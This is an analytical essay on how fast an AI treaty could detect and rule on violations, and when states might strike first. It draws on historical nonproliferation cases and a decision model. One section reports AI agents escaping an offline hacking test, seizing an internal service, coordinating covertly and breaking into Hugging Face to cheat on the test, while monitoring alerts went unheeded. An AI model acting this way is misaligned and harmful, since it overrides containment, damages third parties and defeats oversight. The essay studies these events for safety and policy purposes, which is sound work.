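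A good result can also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave well, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether it had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a state with secrets would least want to give.

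Little has been published about how long such reviews take. METR's post lists what METR had access to, but not for how many days. OpenAI called the testing before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet", without giving its length. The 40 days for expert review in the case of A and B is therefore a guess, though an investigation later that summer took about as long.

### From detection to explanation: the Hugging Face break-in

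In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use software tools to pursue a task on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped and went looking for the answers to their test.

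Nobody at OpenAI intended this, and no treaty forbade it, but the investigation had to go through the same stages as a treaty dispute, and most of those stages have dates. The following account comes from OpenAI's technical report, except for the publication date of the independent analysis.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in a training run get onto the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices unauthorised access |
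| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal software service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service fails, staff discover the takeover and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
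| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert goes off inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and an independent analysis appear |

The victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion quickly, largely by using its own AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which means at most five days after the intrusion began.

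Attribution took longer. After the announcement, Hugging Face still did not know which AI model had driven the agents, or whether the attackers had used a company's service or a model they had downloaded, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

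The two companies traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Each company held evidence that the other lacked. In a treaty dispute, B would hold evidence that A needed and would have a strong reason to withhold it, so nine days looks like a best case.

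OpenAI then notified Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. A government that discovered its own violation might take longer to disclose it.

Explaining what had happened took by far the longest. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, found many questions still open on 29 July. OpenAI disclosed more at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August, 37 days after it had made the connection and 46 days after the break-in began. That day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page independent analysis.

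Those 37 days are close to the 40 that A's experts had, but OpenAI's investigators had all the records, outside security consultants, and the victim's help. OpenAI also asked the independent experts to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which left out the warnings of May and June. An accused state that could set such limits would keep inspectors from examining what it had known beforehand.

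A may not need the whole explanation before it acts. A council might be able to order B to stop once it knows that B was responsible, which in this case took nine days rather than 46. Acting on an early finding is risky because it gives little idea of intent. On 20 July someone outside OpenAI could reasonably have suspected a deliberate attack, and it took weeks more to show in detail how the agents' attempts to cheat on a test had led to the incident.

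### The warnings inside OpenAI

Detection was slower than Hugging Face's five days suggest. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, one day after the agents had taken over the internal service. The staff on call correctly traced the alert to a hacking test and decided not to stop the test. Nobody recognised how much control the agents had until 5 July, after a service failure. Even then, the incident managers did not realise that the agents had been passing messages to one another.

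About 55 days passed between the unauthorised internet access in late May and the point when OpenAI understood that it had a serious problem outside the company. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says it has no evidence connecting the separate misuse of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May with the July break-in, so this was not one continuous attack that OpenAI watched for eight weeks.

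For a treaty, this means that *d*, the time a violation goes unnoticed, doesn't necessarily end when a sensor detects something. Someone has to understand the alert and have the authority to act on it. Even outside experts can approve of a monitoring system shortly before it fails. In its review of 26 June, METR named OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its own models as a positive sign, and the next day OpenAI's staff let the test continue. This does not refute METR's assessment, because METR was judging whether OpenAI would catch catastrophic misbehaviour, and the break-in mainly involved a different model.

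Stopping the models also took time, although nobody was resisting. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models and locked away the weights. It then found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after the initial discovery. A company can need nine days to find every running copy of its own model, so A should be cautious about assuming that B's model is under control just because B has surrendered a file.

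OpenAI has since set itself a faster standard, under which staff are to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The automatic pause may matter more than the alert, because on 27 June the alert worked but the test continued. The pause would not help investigators explain the problem any faster, but the system would no longer be running while they worked.

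### When monitoring tools would be ready

If 10,000 chips can pass the ceiling in 28 hours, A cannot wait until it suspects a violation to send inspectors. It would need to monitor the chips continuously. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this, which they call layers because each could provide evidence if the others failed.

The technical layers monitor the chips. Security features built into a chip could record its work. Separate devices could intercept data travelling between chips, or measure physical signs such as power use, and compare the results with what the operator has declared. The remaining layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

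Based on 18 expert interviews and a review of earlier research, Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually be confident in such a system. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them, and a state could probably circumvent the technical layers until research advances substantially.

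Whistleblower programmes are simple enough to start now, and they have precedents. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They also can't guarantee speed, because an engineer might report a forbidden run on its first day or a year after it ended.

The technical tools would take years to develop, according to published estimates. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research before they could be used.

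A year later, Scher and colleagues used another 2024 study, by Aarne and colleagues, to estimate how soon monitoring features inside the chips could be ready. Aarne and colleagues had estimated that it would take two to five years to secure these features against a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught, and that weaker versions were possible within months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then, so they restarted the two-to-five-year estimate from 2025. They thought adding the features to existing chips would then take another one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips, while waiting for new chips might take four.

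If those steps follow one another, states could rely on modified chips between about 2028 and 2032. This is a rough guess from a few researchers and assumes the work is funded. The first year of delay suggests that the later date deserves at least as much weight as the earlier one. In November 2026, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers still said the available methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

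A treaty signed before then would have to rely on inspectors stationed permanently at the data centres. Under the MIRI draft, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would supplement the inspectors. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so one promising method is for the operator to connect the chips with slow cables. The chips can then still serve users but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and B would have to replace the cables before it could start training, which would add to *T*.

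This works for training, but Scher and colleagues think dangerous uses of an existing model are much harder to verify. If a model became good enough to do advanced AI research by itself, B could advance its research using chips that were only running a permitted model. When the draft's technical body cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the draft would have the operator switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

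## When does acting alone look better than waiting for a ruling?

On 10 April, A suspects B but cannot be sure. A simple model can compare the risk of waiting too long with the risk of attacking an innocent state. It shows which beliefs push a state towards acting, though it can't determine what a government should do.

### The choice as a calculation

The model needs five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that A's suspicion is right.
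- *h* is the probability that a real violation becomes irreversible before the ruling.
- *L* is A's loss if that happens.
- *R* is A's cost of responding after a ruling that comes in time.
- *C* is A's cost of acting now.

(*R* and *C* are costs here, and have nothing to do with the days and FLOP in the earlier formulas.)

If B is innocent, waiting costs A nothing. If B is guilty, A loses *L* with probability *h* and otherwise pays *R*. Acting alone therefore looks better when

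*C* < *p* × [*h* × *L* + (1 − *h*) × *R*]

In an invented example, *L* = 1,000, *C* = 100, *R* = 50 and *p* = 0.3. If the ruling were sure to come in time, A would lose an average of 15 by waiting, much less than the 100 it would lose by acting. If the ruling were sure to come too late, A would lose an average of 300 by waiting. The average losses from waiting and acting are equal when *h* is about 0.30.

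To convert *h* into days, suppose violations finish at a constant rate and take 30 days on average. Then *h* = 1 − e^(−*t*/30), where *t* is the number of days until the ruling, and *h* reaches the tipping point after about 10.6 days. So A should wait for a ruling that will take 10 days, but not for one that will take 11.

The answer changes with A's confidence:

| Probability that B is guilty (*p*) | Tipping point for *h* | Longest wait A should accept |
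|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 19.3 days |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 10.6 days |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 5.2 days |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 2.0 days |

At *p* = 0.1, waiting is never worse than acting, because even if the ruling is certain to come too late, A's average loss is 100, the same as from acting. Above *p* = 0.1, better intelligence makes A less willing to wait. At *p* = 0.3, the seven weeks that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows from first question to final report would be short enough for A only if violations took at least about 138 days on average.

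If deployment is certain to come before the ruling, *h* is 1 and acting looks better once *p* exceeds *C*/*L*, which is 0.1 here. A is in this position if its guess about B's dates is right. A could then have good reason to act against B even while thinking B was probably innocent.

The choice depends heavily on *L*, which nobody can measure. If A thinks the loss would be 10,000, then at *p* = 0.3 it should wait less than a day. If A thinks it would be 300, it should never act first at that level of suspicion. Two advisers who agree on all the intelligence about B could still give opposite advice because they estimate *L* differently.

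The model leaves out several things that favour waiting. It assumes that acting works, but if sabotage stopped B only half the time, A would need to be twice as sure of B's guilt (0.2 instead of 0.1) when the ruling was certain to be late. It also assumes that A suffers the same harm from hitting a guilty state as an innocent one, although hitting an innocent one would probably do more damage to A's alliances and reputation. But the model also assumes that the ruling is correct and that B obeys it, and waiting is less attractive if A doubts either.

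The model also treats *p* as fixed, although waiting may bring new information. Suppose inspectors could establish for certain within five days whether B was guilty, and A then acted alone, at the full cost of 100, only if B was guilty. The average cost would be about 71, so A should wait for the inspectors. On these numbers, A should wait up to nine days for a clear answer, even with no prospect of a ruling. An early finding about the facts could therefore give A much of the benefit of a ruling.

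### How B's reaction shortens the wait

The analysis so far assumes that B does not respond, but B can make the same calculation. If B expects A to act early, it may rush to finish. If B cuts its average time to finish from 30 days to 15, the longest wait A should accept at *p* = 0.3 falls from 10.6 days to 5.3. B may also protect its data centres or spread its work over more sites, which raises *C* and could persuade A to hold back. But A can anticipate this too, and may prefer to act before B's precautions are ready.

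Fighting destroys things of value, so some settlement should leave the two states better off than a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why even clear-headed governments fail to find one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. A deal may suit both sides today, but nothing stops one from breaking it after it has grown stronger.

B might sincerely promise never to use its new system against A. Once the system works, though, B can demand more on trade or territory, and A will have to give way. A may therefore prefer to act while it is still strong, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. This can happen even when the two states understand each other perfectly, because no one can hold B to its word.

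Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to avoid an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans, but there was little point in making that promise because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break it. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

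Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let *g* be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and *w* the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when

*g* × (1 − *w*) > *w*

If the new system raised B's chance of winning from 40% to 80%, A would prefer war now if it destroyed less than about 29% of what was at stake. A war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than that, so open war is a poor choice even to prevent a large shift in power. Sabotage may be much less destructive, so a smaller shift could seem to justify it.

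The shift also has to be fast. If B gained the same strength in many small steps, it could offer A enough at each step that fighting wouldn't be worthwhile. A single finished model that changed the balance within weeks would leave no time for such offers.

An AI treaty with inspections is meant to solve the commitment problem by letting B make a promise that A can check. This fails if A can only check after B has become stronger.

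Fearon's other explanation for war is private information. B knows whether it is training a forbidden system and A doesn't, but asking may not help, since a guilty B has as much reason to deny it as an innocent one. In Fearon's model, a statement that puts the speaker at no risk or disadvantage does not change what the other side does. By the same reasoning, A could spend the ten days on clarification and *p* could remain unchanged. To change A's mind, B would have to do something that would hurt a guilty state, such as opening the site.

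*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models how secrecy can lead to preventive war. If a state's investment in new military power would be perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the state might invest undetected, its rivals may strike even without conclusive evidence. An AI project that outsiders cannot see into is closer to the second case, even when the state running it is innocent.

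Each side's fear that the other will move first can add to the pressure to act alone. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Powell points out that a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. If A and B both have AI projects, each may worry that the other will sabotage its project while the council deliberates.

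Theorists disagree about how far this can go. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought that a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could lead two states into war, while Powell has argued that it would not if both were rational. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often makes peace impossible by itself. He finds it more plausible that this advantage leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep, which makes an existing dispute, such as the one between A and B, harder to settle.

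### Deterrence by sabotage

If rulings come too late, states might try to manage without them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers already can, because states can sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily. A state that tried to dominate the rest with AI should therefore expect a rival to disable its project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

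Under MAIM, states could respond to a threatening project by escalating from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks on data centres would probably be unnecessary. A state could protect its data centre by burying it, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the project's cost into the hundreds of billions. Hackers or disloyal staff could still get at it.

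On this view, states only need to recognise the situation they are in, without "lengthy treaty negotiations". Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break treaties not backed by a threat of force. They still see a place for inspections, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show rivals that its data centres are doing ordinary work. They also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

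In the model, this proposal lowers *C*. If covert sabotage cost A only 10, then at *p* = 0.3 A would do better to act than to wait even for an immediate ruling, because waiting would still cost 15 on average. B would be innocent in seven out of ten such cases. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that deterrence should keep B from starting a dangerous project, so A would rarely have to act. Deterrence works only if B knows what A will not tolerate and A can see whether B is doing it.

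#### Seeing what a rival is doing

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND about AI that could match people at most tasks. Miles Brundage shares Scher and Thiergart's doubts about judging a data centre's work from the outside. Karl Mueller, another contributor, expects outsiders to struggle to track a rival's progress precisely.

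Under MAIM, espionage has to fill this gap, and it may work better than satellites. But a state that acts on a spy's report may have to act without allies. Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the collection, thinks the main danger is the long, uncertain period before such AI arrives, because states may misjudge their rivals' progress. She suggests that faster and more open development could be safer. Brundage disagrees about speed, and thinks fast competition is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety.

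#### Knowing where the line is

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to sabotage only "destabilizing" projects and leave consumer services alone. They admit that defining the thresholds is a hard problem with no simple technical solution. METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest how hard it is. If states A and B set different thresholds, B could cross A's without knowing it.

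Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten military action against a state whose AI clearly endangered international security, but only if the state had violated well-defined standards. Pre-emptive strikes become likely partly because such standards don't exist. This is a reason to have an agreement even if its rulings are slow, because B would at least know from the text what could provoke an attack. The MIRI draft combines written limits with the use of force, which it calls Protective Actions.

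#### Keeping sabotage from becoming a war

Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. They regard this as an advantage, since an attack that leaves few traces should cause less diplomatic damage. But they also want every act of sabotage to be clear enough that nobody misreads it, and a state cannot easily achieve both. B may blame A for an ordinary fault and retaliate, or mistake A's sabotage for an ordinary fault and learn nothing about A's resolve.

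Mueller notes that covert attacks are also hard to deter with threats of punishment, because the victim may not know whom to punish. He expects an effective threat would have to involve more harm than an equal blow against the attacker's AI industry. Such a threat could deter A, but if it failed, the dispute would already be more serious than the original sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but questions how long deterrence could last. Better surveillance and security might make AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. States could then threaten only missile attacks, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. In the model, *C* would rise steeply, so A would have to either tolerate B's project or risk a war over it.

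#### Denying chips instead

A quieter way to act alone is to keep rivals from getting the means to build advanced AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They expect China to cheat on any agreement and want the United States to restrict China's access to chips, manufacturing tools and expertise as broadly as possible.

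This policy does not require suspicion of a particular violation, so it avoids the wait for a ruling. But it works slowly, and it would not stop B from carrying out a run on chips it already owned. Dodge and Hochberg also describe serious leaks in today's export controls, including smuggled servers and Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that the advantage from controlling these supplies would halve in five to ten years. Their case against verification also rests more on assertion than evidence. They do not examine the layered monitoring that Baker and colleagues proposed, and they say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote their section on the state of AI.

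### Whether a race invites attack

Some American strategists would instead respond to the fear of falling behind by trying to win the race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop human-level AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for such a project are also reasons for rivals to attack it.

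Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own assumptions. If the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and other states understand this, then those states have reason to intervene before it is finished. They might judge that they could keep an attack limited, and that even some risk of nuclear retaliation was better than permanent weakness. The racing state could avoid intervention only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the reason for racing. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible for so large a project, and the third possibility means a close race that the state might lose.

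An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, uses Fearon's theory to reach a similar conclusion, that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman regard the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would race whatever the other did. Verification can solve a trust dilemma if it shows each state quickly enough that the other is holding back. Their conclusion depends on states mainly wanting to survive. A government that wanted dominance might race even if it was sure that nobody else would.

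### Would AI shift power suddenly enough?

These arguments for early action assume that B's system would make B much stronger very soon. Fearon, whose theory explains why such a shift in power could lead to war, doubts that AI would shift power that much. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a state whose rival had far better AI. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

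To overcome that protection, B would need to destroy nearly all of A's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. To destroy them, B would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at once, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation it could never properly rehearse. A could make this harder with cheap decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon also expects delays between an AI's idea for a weapon and an army's use of it, because people still have to build factories, make the weapon and train with it.

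If he is right, *L* is smaller than advocates of early action suppose, and A has time to respond after B finishes. With the invented numbers, lowering the loss from 1,000 to 300 made waiting the better choice at *p* = 0.3. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual improvement would probably not give anyone a decisive advantage, since other states could keep up with their own projects.

Fearon's argument is strongest on conquest. He accepts that AI might help a state seize less vital territory, and gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting disables American forces early on. He also thinks a state could gain a large short-term advantage if its AI disabled an enemy's military communications while protecting its own, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. In such cases, A could lose a lot even if its survival were not threatened.

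Leaders may also act because they expect a sudden shift, whether or not it would happen. Mueller does not expect the most advanced kind of AI before the 2030s and thinks armies would need several more years to absorb it, but still argues that beliefs matter more for stability than the real rate of progress. A government convinced that *L* is 10,000 will behave as if it were. Correcting that belief could do as much for peace as a faster inspection, but a rival would struggle to do it, because B would say its system was harmless whether or not it was.

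Another danger, which nuclear deterrence does not address, is that AI systems could threaten security by acting on their own. Fearon says he has no considered view on this, but it is one of the outcomes that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to prevent. If B lost control of its system, A's nuclear weapons would not protect A, and the loss could be enormous even if armies adopted AI slowly. But B would suffer too, so if A could persuade B that the danger was real, B would have its own reason to stop without waiting for a ruling.

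## Have states waited for inspectors when they feared being too late?

No government is known to have attacked an AI project over a suspected treaty violation, but several have had to choose between attacking and waiting for inspectors when the concern was nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea and made a deal instead.

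### Osirak, 1981

In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, usually called Osirak, from France and began building it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA inspections.

Israeli aircraft wrecked Iraq's reactor on 7 June 1981, before Iraq had started it. No complaint against Iraq was waiting for a ruling, and inspectors could not yet catch Iraq misusing the reactor because it was not running. They could have looked for signs of plutonium production once it was, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not want to wait that long. He expected Iraq to start the reactor between July and September, and argued that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over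 Baghdad. He also faced an election on 30 June and doubted that his opponent would order an attack.

Begin's deadline came long before Iraq could have had a bomb. Iraq would still have had to run the reactor, extract the plutonium and build a weapon, which would probably have taken years. In the model, starting the reactor would have sharply raised *C*, the cost of acting, long before *T* ran out. A state can therefore feel that it is running out of time even when there is plenty of time left to complete the procedure.

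The UN Security Council condemned the attack on 19 June in *Resolution 487* (1981), which notes that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had testified that these had worked satisfactorily so far. Israel already had the inspectors' findings and did not trust them. The findings also covered only what Iraq had done up to then, and Israel was worried about what Iraq would do next.

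Historians still disagree about whether the attack helped. Critics argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money at Tuwaitha. IAEA inspectors failed to notice the secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

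If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel delayed a project that inspectors could see but helped create another that was hidden from them. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks in general can have this effect and can give the attacker a false sense of security.

### Iraq, 2002–03

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors spent years dismantling Iraq's weapons programmes, but they left in 1998 and Iraq did not let them back. In 2002 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to revive its nuclear programme. On 8 November the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply" and set a timetable.

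| Step | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq accepts the resolution | 7 days | 13 November, after 5 days |
| Iraq declares its weapons programmes | 30 days | 7 December, after 29 days |
| Inspections resume | 45 days | 27 November, after 19 days |
| Inspectors update the Council | 60 days after inspections resume | 27 January 2003, after 61 days |

Iraq and the inspectors kept to this timetable almost exactly. But the resolution set no date for a conclusion, so the Council's members had never agreed how long the inspections should last.

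Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 27 January he told the Council that Iraq had given his team access to every site it wanted to see, promptly in all but one case. He thought Iraq still had to do more on substance, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). Iraq had not shown what had become of weapons it once had.

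Blix (2003) pointed out in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that by 7 March his team had worked for three months after a four-year gap. He said the remaining work would take months, rather than weeks or years. According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, this estimate assumed that Iraq would cooperate actively and that outside pressure would continue.

The United States had assembled an invasion force around Iraq that it could not easily keep there for long, and its planners preferred not to fight in the summer heat in suits that protect against chemical weapons. On the day Blix asked for months, the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a deadline of 17 March for Iraq, but the Council never adopted it.

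Blix had planned to present a list of the remaining disarmament tasks on 27 March. He brought it forward by ten days at the Council's request, according to UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections*. On 17 March President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country. The inspectors left on 18 March, after 111 days of work. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) recalls that he introduced the list on 19 March, the day the war began, and that the Council "naturally took no decision" on it.

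An American-led team then searched Iraq and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Giving Blix the months he wanted might have prevented a war over weapons that did not exist, although inspectors can rarely prove that a country is hiding nothing.

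Nobody had identified anything that Iraq would finish in the spring of 2003, so the urgency came mainly from the American army's schedule. But several Council members thought Iraq was disarming only because an attack seemed imminent, and Blix himself counted on continued pressure. If inspectors get access only because of a military threat, their time is limited by how long the army can stay in place. Waiting until the autumn might have meant sending some of the troops home, and Iraq might then have stopped cooperating.

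### Iran, 2025–26

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which can be raised fairly quickly to the roughly 90% used in weapons. By the IAEA's measure, this was enough for 10 bombs if enriched further. Iran could probably have produced the material for a first bomb within weeks, though a working weapon would have taken longer. Israel claimed that Iran was moving towards building a weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, and Iran denied that it wanted one.

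President Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal. Talks began on 12 April, so the deadline fell on about 11 June. The next day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because Iran had not cooperated with a long investigation into nuclear material at undeclared sites. The board counted failures going back to 2019, so the finding had taken about six years.

Also on 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to immediate access. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026). Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet again on 15 June. On 19 June Trump said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites.

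The IAEA's procedure continued afterwards, because the board's finding did not itself refer Iran to the Security Council. The board made that referral on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Security Council was still unlikely to do much because Russia and China could veto any measures.

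The main events after the finding were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran; the United States joins on 22 June |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo how inspections could resume |
| 20 November 2025 | The IAEA's board demands information about the uranium; Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
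| 17 and 26 February 2026 | The United States and Iran hold talks in Geneva |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again |
| 7 April 2026 | Trump announces a two-week ceasefire |
| June 2026 | A new ceasefire agreement allows 60 days for talks, but soon breaks down |
| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board refers Iran to the Security Council |

#### The nuclear programme

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran has probably lost much of its ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, at least for now.

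Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in early 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the uranium Iran had already enriched to 60% had survived the attacks. The IAEA thinks more than 200 kg of it is at one site. Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much the nuclear programme can still do, although Trump said in 2025 that the attacks had "obliterated" it.

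#### The inspections

The IAEA carried out inspections in Iran almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency warned Iran on 30 July that it was already overdue to check highly enriched uranium under its one-month goal.

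Inspectors did regain some access. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had not damaged, and the other contained no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the damaged sites. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) explains, the agency could not establish what was happening at damaged sites without going there.

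After the February attacks the agency lost even this limited access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) lists only one inspection since then, at the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September, but in November they still could not visit the other sites or account for the uranium. They have never seen the new Isfahan plant and do not know exactly where it is.

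Iran says it will not open the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and the United States has met its conditions. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has also said that Iran built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Those threats are a convenient excuse for a government that was hiding things long before 2025. But attacks do give even an innocent state a reason to keep its sites' locations secret, because inspectors' reports could help an enemy choose targets.

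#### The later fighting

The United States and Israel, which had attacked Iran in June 2025, attacked again on 28 February 2026, days before technical talks were due in Vienna. Business Standard's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026) reports nearly 900 air strikes in the opening operation, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on American bases and on ships in the Gulf.

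Neither ceasefire led to a lasting settlement. Boston 25 News' *Iran's president says Iran would return to ceasefire agreement if US does* reported that the two sides were still exchanging fire at the end of August. In November Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over", but JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026) cites a CBS report that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive. By 4 December mediation had almost stalled, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. Iran's president complained that day that his country had been attacked three times during negotiations, but said it was still willing to talk.

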